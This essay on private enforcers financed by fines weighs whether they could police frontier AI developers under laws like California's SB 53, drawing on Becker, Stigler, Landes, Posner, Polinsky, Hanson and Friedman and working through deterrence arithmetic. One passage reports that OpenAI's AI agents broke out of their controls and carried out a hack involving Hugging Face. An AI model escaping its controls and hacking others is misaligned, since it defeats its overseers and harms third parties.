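# Private Enforcement Bodies Financed by Fines, and Whether They Could Enforce AI Safety Rules

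## What a fine-financed private enforcer is

A fine-financed enforcer is a non-governmental body funded wholly or mainly by the penalties or settlements it collects from those it pursues. An anti-cruelty act in the New York Legislature's *New York Revised Statutes 1867* set up an early, similar arrangement. Agents of a private charity, the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), whom the county sheriff had designated could arrest offenders and bring them before a court. Every fine the county collected under the act went to the society.

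The same arrangement could in principle apply to AI. A small non-profit could read the safety reports that AI companies publish, find that one company released a model without a required safeguard, obtain a penalty of a few million dollars, and pay its staff from the money. It is an open legal and economic question whether such a body could credibly police the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

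In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety plan called for. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied, and that the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General may sue for it. If the allegation is correct, the Midas Project has done much of an enforcer's work, but SB 53 does not pay it for that work.

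### Five tasks

Enforcement involves five tasks: writing the rule, detecting the breach, bringing the case, judging it, and keeping the fine. "Private enforcement" can mean giving any of these tasks to a private party, so it helps to ask which ones each design makes private.

*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) summarizes a radical version of private enforcement proposed by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. Private individuals and firms would investigate violations, catch the violators and prosecute them. A successful enforcer would keep the entire fine, and an unsuccessful one would pay the defendant's legal expenses. The paper points out that the idea has precedent. For centuries England had no public prosecutors; the authorities paid bounties for convictions, and the Crown split fines with whoever had enforced the law. England gradually gave up this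 system during the nineteenth century.

Under one proposal for AI, the legislature would not write the rules either. In *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023), Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner suggest that developers release models and training data under licences with ethical conditions, such as a duty to label deepfakes. A "quasi-governmental" body would enforce all the licences together and could fine offenders. They call this scheme Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE) and don't specify who would sit on the body or where it would reside.

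| Design | Writes the rule | Detects the breach | Brings the case | Judges it | Gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 1867 act | Legislature | ASPCA agents, among others | ASPCA agents, among others | Court | ASPCA |
| Becker and Stigler's proposal | State | Private enforcers | Private enforcers | Court | The successful enforcer |
| CAITE | Licensors and the AI community | The enforcement body, with help from whistleblowers | The enforcement body | Apparently the same body | The body collects; its use of the money is unspecified |
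| SB 53 | Legislature, with each large developer writing its own safety plan | Anyone who notices | Attorney General only | Court | The Attorney General recovers it |

The last column determines whether an enforcer is fine-financed. A private body can detect and prosecute offences without being funded by fines. England's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, for example, has long brought cruelty prosecutions while living mostly on donations and legacies. The judging column matters too, because a body that decides guilt and also keeps the fine earns more by convicting more. Most designs leave judging to a court.

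The case for paying private enforcers begins with detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain that contract and tort law can rely on private suits because the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, and the victim of an accident usually knows who caused it. But when an AI company skips a safety test, there may be no victim yet, and there may never be one. The people who could notice are employees, competitors and outside watchdogs, none of whom has suffered a loss to sue over. A share of the penalty would give them a reason to spend months on a case.

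### Where the power to make someone pay comes from

Anyone can announce that a company broke a safety rule, but a private body needs legal power to collect money for the violation. That power can come from a statute, an agreement, or property the body owns.

A statute can let private persons sue or prosecute over breaches that did not injure them. This is the broadest of the three powers because it reaches everyone the law covers, whether or not they consented. The legislature that grants it can narrow or revoke it. The ASPCA's agents held this kind of power. California withheld it from outside groups by letting only the Attorney General seek SB 53's penalties.

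A company can also agree to enforcement by joining an association or signing a contract, accepting in advance that someone will inspect it and charge it for breaches. Often no court is involved because, as Landes and Posner observe, the threat of taking one's business elsewhere enforces most contracts. The difficulty is getting a company to sign and keeping it from leaving once enforcement becomes expensive. To induce AI developers to join, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by a government, certify those that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misuse their models. A certifier would have leverage because a developer that lost its certificate would lose this protection. That leverage would still depend on the state, since only the law can grant protection from liability.

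Property owners can exclude others from using what they own, so they can charge for its use. A firm that buys up patents can demand payment from companies that use the patented inventions, even though it never made anything itself. Firms that live on such demands are called "patent trolls", and Schmit and Wagner call their licence enforcer a "troll for good" after them. A developer that trains its own models on data from elsewhere needs no licence, so the enforcer cannot demand anything from it. Undark reports the proposers' reply that holdouts would forgo a growing pool of shared models and data and would find it harder and harder to survive alone. That may be true of small firms, but it is less plausible for the largest developers, which build their own models and have the least need of anyone else's.

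A body with none of these powers can publish what it finds and complain to the authorities, as the Midas Project did. It cannot legally demand money from a violator for keeping quiet, because that is blackmail, a crime. Landes and Posner count blackmail as an "unconventional" form of private enforcement, since the blackmailer finds a violation and extracts up to what the violator would pay to escape punishment.

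### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economic theory of enforcement starts from a comparison that a would-be violator makes. Let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule, *f* the fine, and *p* the probability that the violator is caught and made to pay. The product *p* × *f* is the expected fine. On the assumption that violators care only about averages and not about risk as such, Polinsky and Shavell give the condition for a violation:

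*g* > *p* × *f*

If the violation does harm *h* to other people, the fine that makes the violator take full account of it is

*f* = *h* / *p*

so that the expected fine equals the harm. A violator who escapes three times out of four should pay four times the harm when caught.

In an invented example, a developer can save $3 million by skipping a safety test, which causes an expected $4 million of harm to others. The chance of having to pay a fine is one in four. If the fine is $10 million, the expected fine is only $2.5 million, so the developer skips the test. Under the formula, the fine should be $16 million, which raises the expected fine to $4 million and makes running the test cheaper. A second developer, for which the same test would cost $5 million, would still skip it. Under the theory, this is the right result, because the test would cost more than the harm it prevents.

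Suppose the government can choose the detection rate as well as the fine. It could catch one violator in four and charge $16 million, or catch one in twenty and charge $80 million. The expected fine is $4 million either way, so both options deter developers equally. But catching one in four might take fifty investigators, while catching one in twenty might take ten, and collecting $80 million costs little more than collecting $16 million. The second option would save forty salaries, which is why a high fine with a low detection rate looks cheap to a government. By this reasoning, the fine should rise until it takes everything the violator owns. Polinsky and Shavell trace the argument to a 1968 article by Becker.

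A high fine with a low detection rate may not deter a company that cannot pay the full amount. A company with $40 million in assets cannot pay $80 million. At a detection rate of one in twenty, its expected fine is $2 million, less than the $3 million it saves by skipping the test, so it skips the test. Economists call such a violator judgment-proof. An extreme fine is also not ideal when violators dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin harms them beyond the money they pay. Even without these problems, a government would stop a little short of full deterrence. The last violators it deters gain almost as much as the harm they do, so stopping them brings little benefit but still requires paying investigators.

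All of this assumes that the enforcer does not care how large the fine is. The $80 million fine was supposed to save money on investigators, but it gives a body financed by fines a reason to hire more of them. Landes and Posner based their case against Becker and Stigler on this difference.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and safety norms

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

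A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and lists what it must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the developer will apply when a model crosses them, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of the model's weights (its learned numbers) against theft. The statute calls these risks "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI's safety framework is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by level of risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity.

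These documents began as safety norms, expectations that developers accept, or profess to accept, without any legal penalty for ignoring them. With a binding rule, someone can make violators pay. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that officials can enforce. Since January 2026, the statute has prohibited large developers from departing from their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the Californian approach as a bargain in which companies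 design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims about it.

The developer therefore writes much of the rule that binds it, and may change that rule as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a passage in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that its model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nolan also quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. An enforcer financed by fines would have to win that argument in court before it received any money.

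A fine-financed enforcer would also have to pass over dangerous events that break no rule, because there would be no penalty to collect. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of their controls and carried out a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement provisions. A watchdog funded by donations can still campaign over such an event.

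### Three positions

Becker and Stigler would let private enforcers keep the fines, so that anyone able to prove a violation has a reason to look for one. Opponents would keep enforcement largely public because a body funded by penalties will pursue the violations that pay best, which may not be the most harmful ones. A middle option, of which Ball's certifiers are one version, is private enforcement under public control. Private bodies do much of the work, and a government decides which bodies may do it and what powers they have.

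## The case for letting private enforcers keep the fines

### Bribery and competition

The argument begins with bribery. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) argued that a salaried official gains less from a conviction than the offender loses, so both can profit from a bribe. Suppose an inspector finds a breach that carries a $5 million fine. Winning the case might be worth $50,000 to the inspector in better chances of promotion, while the company would pay up to $5 million to avoid the fine. A bribe between those amounts leaves both better off, and the fine does little to deter a company that expects to pay a $200,000 bribe instead.

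An enforcer who keeps the whole fine would accept less than $5 million only to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and the company has no reason to offer more. Even if they settle privately, the company pays about as much as a court would have fined it, so the threat of a fine still deters violations.

Garoupa and Klerman show in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that bribery becomes profitable again when the enforcer's reward is smaller than the fine. If the reward is larger than the fine, an enforcer can pay someone to break the law, turn that person in and share the profit.

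They also show that competition can stop bribery even when the reward is smaller than the fine. Bribing one enforcer is useless if many hold the evidence, because another will bring the same case, but it works if only one holds it. They compared this model with English practice between 1200 and 1900 and report that corruption appeared where the theory predicted it. Both situations could arise with AI. Anyone can compare a developer's published safety report with its safety framework, but only a few employees may know that the company skipped an internal test.

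Competition should also make detection cheaper. Landes and Posner modelled Becker and Stigler's plan as an industry in which the first firm to convict an offender keeps the fine. In their model, firms enter until the fines they collect just cover their costs, so a firm with more expensive methods than its rivals would lose money. The state sets the fine and leaves the firms to find the cheapest way to convict offenders.

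An enforcer earns nothing, however, from convicting someone who cannot pay. In those cases the state would pay the enforcer and imprison the offender, which would bring back some of the public expense the plan was meant to avoid.

### Hanson's fine-insured bounty

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would require everyone to carry insurance so that fines are paid even when offenders cannot afford them. He proposed this scheme, the fine-insured bounty, for criminal law in general in a 2018 Overcoming Bias blog post, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. The state would still decide which acts are crimes and how hard to discourage each one, and courts would still decide who is guilty. Private parties would take over detection, prosecution and most decisions about punishment.

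The state first sets a fine for each offence. In a later post, Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson starts from the standard fine, harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, and adds the cost of enforcement. With *c* for the enforcement cost of each conviction, the fine is

*F* = *h* / *p* + *c*

The state then sets a separate bounty, *B*. Potential offenders and their insurers decide how hard to work at preventing the offence based on the fine, and hunters decide how hard to work at detecting it based on the bounty. Becker and Stigler used one sum for both purposes. With two, the state can raise the fine without attracting more hunters. The bounty could also start low and rise with the time since the offence, so that the state pays little for easy cases and hard ones eventually become worth pursuing.

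Under Hanson's proposal, anyone may gather evidence, persuade a court and claim the bounty. Hunters can also claim bounties for exposing each other, which matters to Hanson because his main complaint about public police is that they protect each other. Hunters must pay for any harm they cause while investigating. Since several might pursue the same offender, Overcoming Bias' *Expand Bounty Hunting* suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome, to estimate each hunter's chance of winning. The first hunter whose chance passes a set threshold gets the right to prosecute.

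In *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson would require everyone to hold insurance that can pay a fine of at least a few million dollars. Without it, a poor offender could ignore most of the fine, and a rich party could win by threatening to spend more on lawyers than its opponent has. If insurance were voluntary, the people with the least to lose would go without it, so going uninsured is the one offence that Hanson would punish with something other than a fine. He would also bar insurers from dropping a client except at a known renewal date, so that an insurer could not cancel the policy as hunters close in on the client.

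An insurer that must pay the fine has a reason to watch its client. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?*, his short version of the scheme, Hanson says people might accept curfews, ankle bracelets, letting the insurer read their emails, or sharing punishment with associates if any one of them offends, in return for a lower premium. For a company, the equivalents would be audits and access to its records.

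Hanson's evidence that private hunters can do such work comes from bail. In the United States, commercial bond companies guarantee that defendants will appear in court, and bounty hunters retrieve those who flee. *Expand Bounty Hunting* quotes a 2008 *New York Times* report that these companies' clients are more likely to appear for trial than defendants released in other ways, and more likely to be recaptured if they run. According to the report, the companies also choose their clients carefully, which may explain some of the difference. Bail hunters also know whom they are looking for, whereas an enforcer of AI safety rules would first have to discover that a violation had happened.

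### Premiums for a careful and a careless developer

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the skipped safety test ($4 million of expected harm, a one-in-four chance of making the developer pay), hunters spend $2 million on each conviction. Hanson's formula gives a fine of

$4 million / 0.25 + $2 million = $18 million

Hanson expects free entry to push hunters' average costs towards the bounty, so the bounty would be about $2 million. The state could use the other $16 million to compensate victims or keep it as revenue.

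An insurer has to charge at least what it expects to pay out, which is the chance that the client breaks the rule in a given year, times the chance of conviction if it does, times $18 million. The premiums below leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Developer | Chance of a violation in a year | Chance of a conviction in a year | Expected harm to others | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
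| Careful | 2% | 0.5% | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Careless | 60% | 15% | $2.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Careless, with the insurer's auditor on site | 10% | 2.5% | $400,000 | $450,000 |

Each premium equals the expected harm plus the expected cost of enforcement, so each developer pays every year for the risk it imposes on others. If the auditor costs $300,000 a year, the careless developer saves $2.25 million in premiums by agreeing to be audited. A start-up with only $5 million in assets could never pay an $18 million fine, but it would have to pay $2.7 million for a policy before it could operate.

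The insurer has to tell careful developers from careless ones before any of them breaks a rule. *The Forward*, an essay on the Extinction Bounties website, which applies Hanson's scheme to AI, explains how developers might reveal which kind they are. A developer with nothing to hide agrees to share its access logs in return for a lower premium. As more developers do this, those who refuse look riskier and their premiums rise. The essay cites aviation as a precedent, because insurers routinely refuse to cover airlines that fall short on maintenance and training. Aviation insurers have long accident records to work from, and AI insurers would have none for catastrophes. But AI insurers would be pricing the chance of a conviction, which could be far more common.

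A reader who commented on *Who Vouches For You?* objected that insurers would prefer not to look for evidence against their clients. An insurer loses money when a court convicts its client, so it gains if incriminating records never exist. Hanson's scheme partly allows for this by charging larger fines to clients who choose more privacy, because they are harder to catch. But this only accounts for privacy written into the contract, so an insurer could still gain by advising its client to delete the logs.

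### Hush money

In the example, a hunter with good evidence can earn $2 million in court, while a conviction would cost the insurer $18 million. If the insurer pays the hunter $10 million to stay quiet, both are $8 million better off. Hanson's proposal separates the bounty from the fine, which brings back the opportunity for bribery that Becker and Stigler had removed.

Hanson accepts this and lists obstacles to such deals. The insurer cannot be sure that other hunters won't find the same evidence, or buy it from the hunter it has just paid. The hunter might be bluffing, or might be recording the conversation to use as further proof. A hunter can always come back for more money, so the insurer would have to spread its payments over time. Hanson thinks these obstacles are not enough to prevent deals when the fine is more than about three times the bounty, and in that case he would ban most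 contact between hunters and insurers. But a hunter who saw an offence coming could then no longer sell the insurer a warning, and would do better to wait for the crime and collect the bounty. Hanson would leave prevention to the insurers.

Hanson could avoid the problem by setting the bounty close to the fine, which *Expand Bounty Hunting* says "avoids many problems". But hunters would then enter the business until they were spending about $18 million per conviction on a violation that does $4 million of harm. Hanson observes that when most of an offence's cost comes from hunting, it becomes tempting to legalize it.

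### Bounties on AI development

Several writers have proposed applying this scheme to AI, but no government has adopted any of their proposals. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces the idea to an April 2023 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where users have long discussed AI risk. The essay's pseudonymous author, Virtual Instinct, proposed fining anyone who advances AI capabilities and rewarding whoever reports them. Virtual Instinct argued that even a moderate fine would discourage people from the work if any colleague could turn them in.

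The Extinction Bounties site, whose author has asked for anonymity, developed the idea at length in 2025. Its disclaimer calls the contents "research hypotheses" that would need statutory authority. The author considers Hanson's full scheme too powerful for everyday life, where people want police to have the discretion to let an offender off with a warning. The site therefore proposes bounties only for technologies that could end civilization, such as misaligned AI and engineered pandemics.

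Proponents argue that a large reward would recruit far more watchers than any agency could employ. Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* illustrates this with a $1,000 fine for littering, paid to whoever reports it first. A $50 camera would pay for itself with one offender, and the author expects professional hunters to bring detection "close to 100%". Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* argues that AI projects should be easier to find than litterers, because training a frontier model requires specialized chips and many skilled employees, and both leave traces.

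Those employees are also potential informants. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 1%, the chance is 63% for a project of 100 people and over 99% for one of 500. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member does best by betraying the others first. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues who all believe their work is safe, or who all hold shares in the company, may all stay silent.

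*The Gist* supports the claim with American whistleblower awards. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, spent seven years documenting covert payments to doctors. He received about $266 million when the company settled for $900 million in 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 insiders since 2011. These awards are good evidence that large rewards bring insiders forward, but weak evidence for near-certain detection, because nobody can count unreported frauds.

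Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* describes how offenders who expect to be caught could confess first and collect the bounty on their own offence. It argues that this would work only once per person, because the confession would make them too expensive to insure in the same industry again. Hanson would instead give confessors a lower fine and no bounty. His version is safer, because a confessor who recovers the whole fine has lost no money by offending.

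The size of the fine is harder to settle. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a human life at $10 million and multiplies by 8.2 billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then amounts to $82 billion of expected harm, and dividing by the chance of detection would make the fine larger still. The author concedes that no one could credibly impose such fines and suggests $1 million per person instead, which hunters could claim again for each further day of work. The author expects this to be enough to make talented researchers change jobs, since they have other good careers available. That is plausible for individuals, but the fine would no longer match the expected harm, and Hanson was willing to let insurers and clients choose their own precautions only because it did. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would also owe $1 billion for each day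 of work, which few companies could pay for long.

### Reach across borders

Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* acknowledges that developers could move elsewhere if only one or two countries adopted the scheme. Its preferred remedy is a treaty. Failing that, it suggests that a coalition of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia pass matching laws. The list leaves out China, which also has leading developers.

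*The Goal* calls the international side "secretly the hardest part". As a last resort, the United States could act alone and fine any offender who does business with Americans, wherever the offence took place. It already applies its foreign bribery law and financial sanctions this way. Those laws work best against companies that need American customers or banks, and a state-backed project abroad might need neither.

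### Collusion, false accusations and chilled research

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists three weaknesses in the scheme, the first of which is collusion. A hunter who could claim $10 million of a $50 million fine might accept $15 million from the laboratory to keep quiet. The site's history of the idea offers competition as the remedy, since a second hunter would have a reason to expose both parties. As Garoupa and Klerman's model implies, that works only if the second hunter can get the evidence. It may fail when only a handful of people know about a training run.

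To deter false accusations, *The Catches* relies on paying hunters only when they win a conviction. Hanson adds sceptical courts and heavy penalties for faking evidence, and Becker and Stigler would make a losing enforcer pay the defendant's legal costs. These rules discourage hopeless cases, but they do less to discourage doubtful ones that a company would rather settle than fight, especially where the hunter owes nothing for losing.

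The author thinks perhaps the biggest concern is that, if fines are massive and the law defines violations poorly, researchers may avoid any advanced work, including work on making AI safer. Yet *The Goal* recommends leaving the offence "a little fuzzy". Existing models would be acceptable, and training a more powerful one is "probably fine-worthy". Under that definition, every frontier developer's ordinary business might be an offence, and neither insurers nor bounty hunters could predict how a court would rule. The offence would be much clearer if bounties were paid for proving that a developer broke its own published safety framework, although OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what one passage of OpenAI's framework required.

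## The case against letting private enforcers keep the fines

### High fines and too much policing

Becker and Stigler proposed letting the enforcer keep the whole fine to remove the motive for bribery. Landes and Posner objected that the size of the fine would then determine both how strongly the law deters violators and how much private firms spend on catching them. If a government raised the fine to save money on policing, these firms would spend more on it.

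In the earlier example of the skipped safety test, a government could charge $80 million and catch one violator in twenty with ten investigators, instead of catching one in four with fifty. Suppose an investigator costs $200,000 a year and developers commit twenty violations a year. Ten investigators would then cost $2 million and win one conviction. A public agency can stop there. Private firms would earn $80 million for $2 million of wages, so they would hire more people. With fifty investigators catching one violator in four, the expected fine would be $20 million, five times the $4 million of harm. Developers would then run tests costing up to $20 million each to prevent $4 million of harm. Violations would become rarer, but even one conviction a year would bring in eight times the fifty investigators' wages, so firms would keep hiring.

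The general argument is short. Let *s* be the amount that enforcers spend per violation, and *p*(*s*) the chance that this spending leads to a conviction. The average cost of a conviction is *s* / *p*(*s*). Firms enter the business as long as the fine is larger than that cost, so entry stops when

*f* = *s* / *p*(*s*)

Each extra dollar adds less to the chance of conviction than the one before, so the right-hand side rises as *s* rises. A higher fine therefore leads firms to spend more per violation and detect a larger share of violations. This holds even when the fine deters so many people that total convictions fall, because firms spend more on each remaining violator. Under ideal public enforcement, a higher fine instead allows the government to catch fewer violators.

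The government could respond by lowering the fine. Landes and Posner find that the best fine under private enforcement is usually lower than the maximum violators could pay, but that private firms still catch more violators at that fine than a public agency should. They call this the overenforcement theorem.

Competition among enforcers makes over-enforcement worse. Any firm can pursue any violator, so when one firm convicts more of them, it deters some violations that its rivals would have collected fines on. The firm has no reason to care about that loss. A single enforcer would bear the whole loss and so would police less, though Landes and Posner thought it would still police too much.

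The theorem applies only when detection is expensive. If violations are obvious, more spending catches nobody new, and a fine that covers the harm and the cost of the case is enough. Some AI safety violations are obvious, such as a large developer's failure to publish a safety framework. Enforcers can still waste money racing to file such cases first. In Landes and Posner's example, a violation does $9 of harm and costs $1 to prosecute, so the fine is $10 and whoever files first makes $9 for very little work. Several enforcers might prepare the same case, or file complaints against large companies without evidence and wait for someone who has it to buy the claim.

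Polinsky and Shavell give this race as one reason for public enforcement and add two more. A private firm may not build an expensive information system, such as a fingerprint database, because it may be unable to capture the full benefit. Enforcers also sometimes need to use force to gather evidence, and governments rarely want private parties to do that.

Landes and Posner looked for signs that governments try to avoid overenforcement. The US Internal Revenue Service had repeatedly told Congress that extra spending on enforcement would bring in far more tax than it cost, but Congress kept refusing the money. The service also paid informers no more than 10% of the tax their tips recovered, which kept the business of informing small. Both facts fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that legislators dislike tax audits. Landes and Posner call these findings "highly tentative".

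### Large harms and too little policing

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached the opposite result for violations that do great harm. Unlike a government, a private enforcer financed by fines cannot run at a loss. When enforcement works well, few people break the rule and few fines come in, but the enforcer still has to pay the investigators who deter violations.

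Polinsky illustrates this with an example in which the gain from a violation varies evenly between 0 and 1 across potential violators. Each has wealth of 1, which is therefore the largest fine anyone can pay. Catching a fraction *p* of violators costs 0.25*p*. With the fine set at 1, people break the rule if their gain is greater than *p*, so a fraction 1 − *p* of them do. Enforcers catch a fraction *p* of these, and their revenue is

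*p* × (1 − *p*)

Revenue from fines peaks when enforcers catch half of violators. It falls to zero if they catch nobody, and also if they are certain to catch every violator, because then nobody breaks the rule.

Competing enforcers enter until revenue only just covers cost:

*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25*p*, which gives *p* = 0.75

A single enforcer stops where profit, *p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25*p*, is highest:

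1 − 2*p* = 0.25, which gives *p* = 0.375

A public agency that wants the best result for society compares costs and benefits differently. By raising *p* slightly, it deters the people whose gain is about equal to *p*. Each of them would have done harm *h*, so society saves *h* and gives up a gain of *p*. The agency should continue until the difference equals the extra cost of 0.25:

*p* = *h* − 0.25, up to a maximum of 1

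The table gives the result for a moderate harm and a large one. The net loss is the harm done, minus the violators' gains, plus the cost of enforcement.

| Enforcer | Detection rate if harm is 0.7 | Net loss if harm is 0.7 | Detection rate if harm is 2 | Net loss if harm is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Single private enforcer | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.91 |
| Competing private enforcers | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
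| Ideal public agency | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |

When the harm is 0.7, competing enforcers catch 75% of violators although 45% would be best, as Landes and Posner would expect. The single enforcer catches slightly too few and does almost as well as the public agency. When the harm is 2, every violation harms society more than it benefits the violator, so the agency should deter them all, which means spending 0.25 and collecting no fines. Competing enforcers would go bankrupt doing the same. They catch only 75% of violators, and a quarter of potential violators still break the rule, compared with more than 60% under a single enforcer.

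In this second case, public enforcement could cost almost twice as much as private enforcement and still produce a better result. Polinsky proves more generally that public enforcement is better once the harm is large enough, however much more it costs than private enforcement. This result holds if few or no violators gain so much that no possible fine would deter them, if catching everyone would be prohibitively expensive, or if violators have very little to pay with.

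Polinsky reports that Landes and Posner, after reading an early version of his paper, found that their own analysis implied underenforcement was possible. They then held that their theorem also had to assume that violators' wealth does not limit the fine. They had conceded in a footnote to their 1974 paper that the theorem might fail when the largest collectible fine is small compared with the cost of enforcement, but had set that case aside.

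Whether a fine-financed enforcer would overenforce or underenforce an AI safety rule depends on how the expected harm of a violation compares with what the developer can pay. Suppose a skipped test creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million, which a large developer can easily pay, so overenforcement is the likelier danger. But if the skipped test creates a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing ten million people, the expected harm is $10 billion at $10 million per life. Few companies could pay a fine that large, even before it is increased to account for the chance of escaping detection. A fine-financed enforcer could therefore be overzealous about minor rules and too weak on the ones meant to prevent catastrophes.

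### Separate bounties and a single chartered body

As in Hanson's scheme, the government can set the enforcers' reward separately from the fine. Polinsky considers a fixed bounty, *b*, for each conviction, while the fine stays at 1. Competing enforcers now enter until bounties cover their costs, which in his example happens when

*b* = 0.25 / (1 − *p*)

The government can choose any detection rate below 100% and calculate the bounty that produces it. For the moderate harm, a bounty of about 0.45 lowers the detection rate from 75% to the ideal 45%. For the large harm, a bounty of 5 raises it to 95%.

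The second bounty is five times the fine, so at that detection rate fines would cover only a fifth of what the government owes the enforcers, and taxpayers would have to supply the rest. Competitive private enforcement can therefore deter very harmful violations, but fines alone would not cover the bounties.

Separate bounties also bring back the risk of bribes and staged offences. Garoupa and Klerman find that bribery can defeat Polinsky's repair altogether when only one enforcer holds the evidence. The violator pays the enforcer a bribe about equal to the bounty instead of paying the fine, so lowering the bounty also lowers the penalty. In their model, a government that wants the best result for society then sets the bounty equal to the largest possible fine and accepts too much policing.

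A single enforcer with an exclusive right is harder to correct. In Polinsky's example, its most profitable detection rate under a bounty of *b* is

*p* = 0.5 − 0.125 / *b*

A bounty equal to the fine produces a detection rate of 37.5%. A bounty ten times as large raises it to 48.75%, and no bounty raises it above 50%. Beyond that, better detection would deter so many people that convictions would fall, so the enforcer would spend more and earn less.

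A more elaborate scale of payments does not help. Suppose the government pays for convicting 9% of the population. The enforcer can reach that number by catching 90% of violators when 10% of people break the rule, or 10% of violators when 90% do. The payment is the same, but the first costs 0.225 and the second 0.025, so the enforcer earns more from the second. Polinsky proves that no payment based on the number caught can make a single enforcer deter enough people when the harm is large and all or nearly all people can be deterred.

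This is a serious problem for any plan to charter one private body to police frontier developers and pay it by results. With only a handful of companies to watch, the body would soon notice that its success was reducing its income. A non-profit might care about safety more than profit, but it would still have to pay its staff. In Polinsky's example, a single body that sought only to break even could raise the detection rate to 75% at most.

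The government could instead pay the body according to its detection rate, since the risk of being caught is what deters offenders. Polinsky doubts that officials could verify that rate for offences that people can conceal, such as securities fraud, though he thinks they might be able to for pollution. For AI, the nearest practical equivalent would be to pay for each completed inspection, whatever it found. The money would then have to come from a levy or a public budget, because inspecting law-abiding companies produces no fines. A government that cares mainly about revenue might still prefer to let the enforcer keep the fines, even though that design is worse. In Garoupa and Klerman's model, such a government usually favours a single enforcer, because it can sell the exclusive right to collect.

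### Friedman's repair

In *Efficient Institutions for the Private Enforcement of Law* (1984), the economist David Friedman argued that small changes in the rules would remove the flaw that Landes and Posner had found. He proposed that courts set the expected fine instead of the fine itself. If an enforcer catches more violators, the court reduces the fine on each so that the expected fine stays the same. The enforcer receives what it collects, minus the cost of collecting it.

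Polinsky's example is a convenient test. Suppose the court sets the expected fine at *q*. A fraction 1 − *q* of people then break the rule however hard the enforcer works, and each one it convicts pays *q* / *p*. The enforcer's revenue is

*p* × (1 − *q*) × (*q* / *p*) = *q* × (1 − *q*)

Because the detection rate cancels out, an enforcer can no longer raise its income by policing more. Instead, it tries to cut its costs by catching fewer violators and collecting a larger fine from each. It stops raising the fine at the most that violators can pay, or sooner if large fines become too expensive to collect. Becker recommended the same combination of high fines and little policing for governments.

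For the moderate harm, the court would set *q* at 0.45. A single enforcer would then catch 45% of violators, which is exactly the public optimum, and would earn about 0.25 against costs of 0.11. Friedman's rule therefore answers the original overenforcement argument, and for a single enforcer it works where Polinsky's bounties do not.

This arrangement works only if one enforcer owns the claim to each violation. If anyone may collect, enforcement firms will keep entering until no profit is left. By then they would be catching 99% of violators, and the court would have cut the fine to about 0.45. Deterrence would be at the right level, but the firms would together spend more than twice what was needed to achieve it. A skipped safety test may have no victim to own the claim, so the government would have to assign or auction it.

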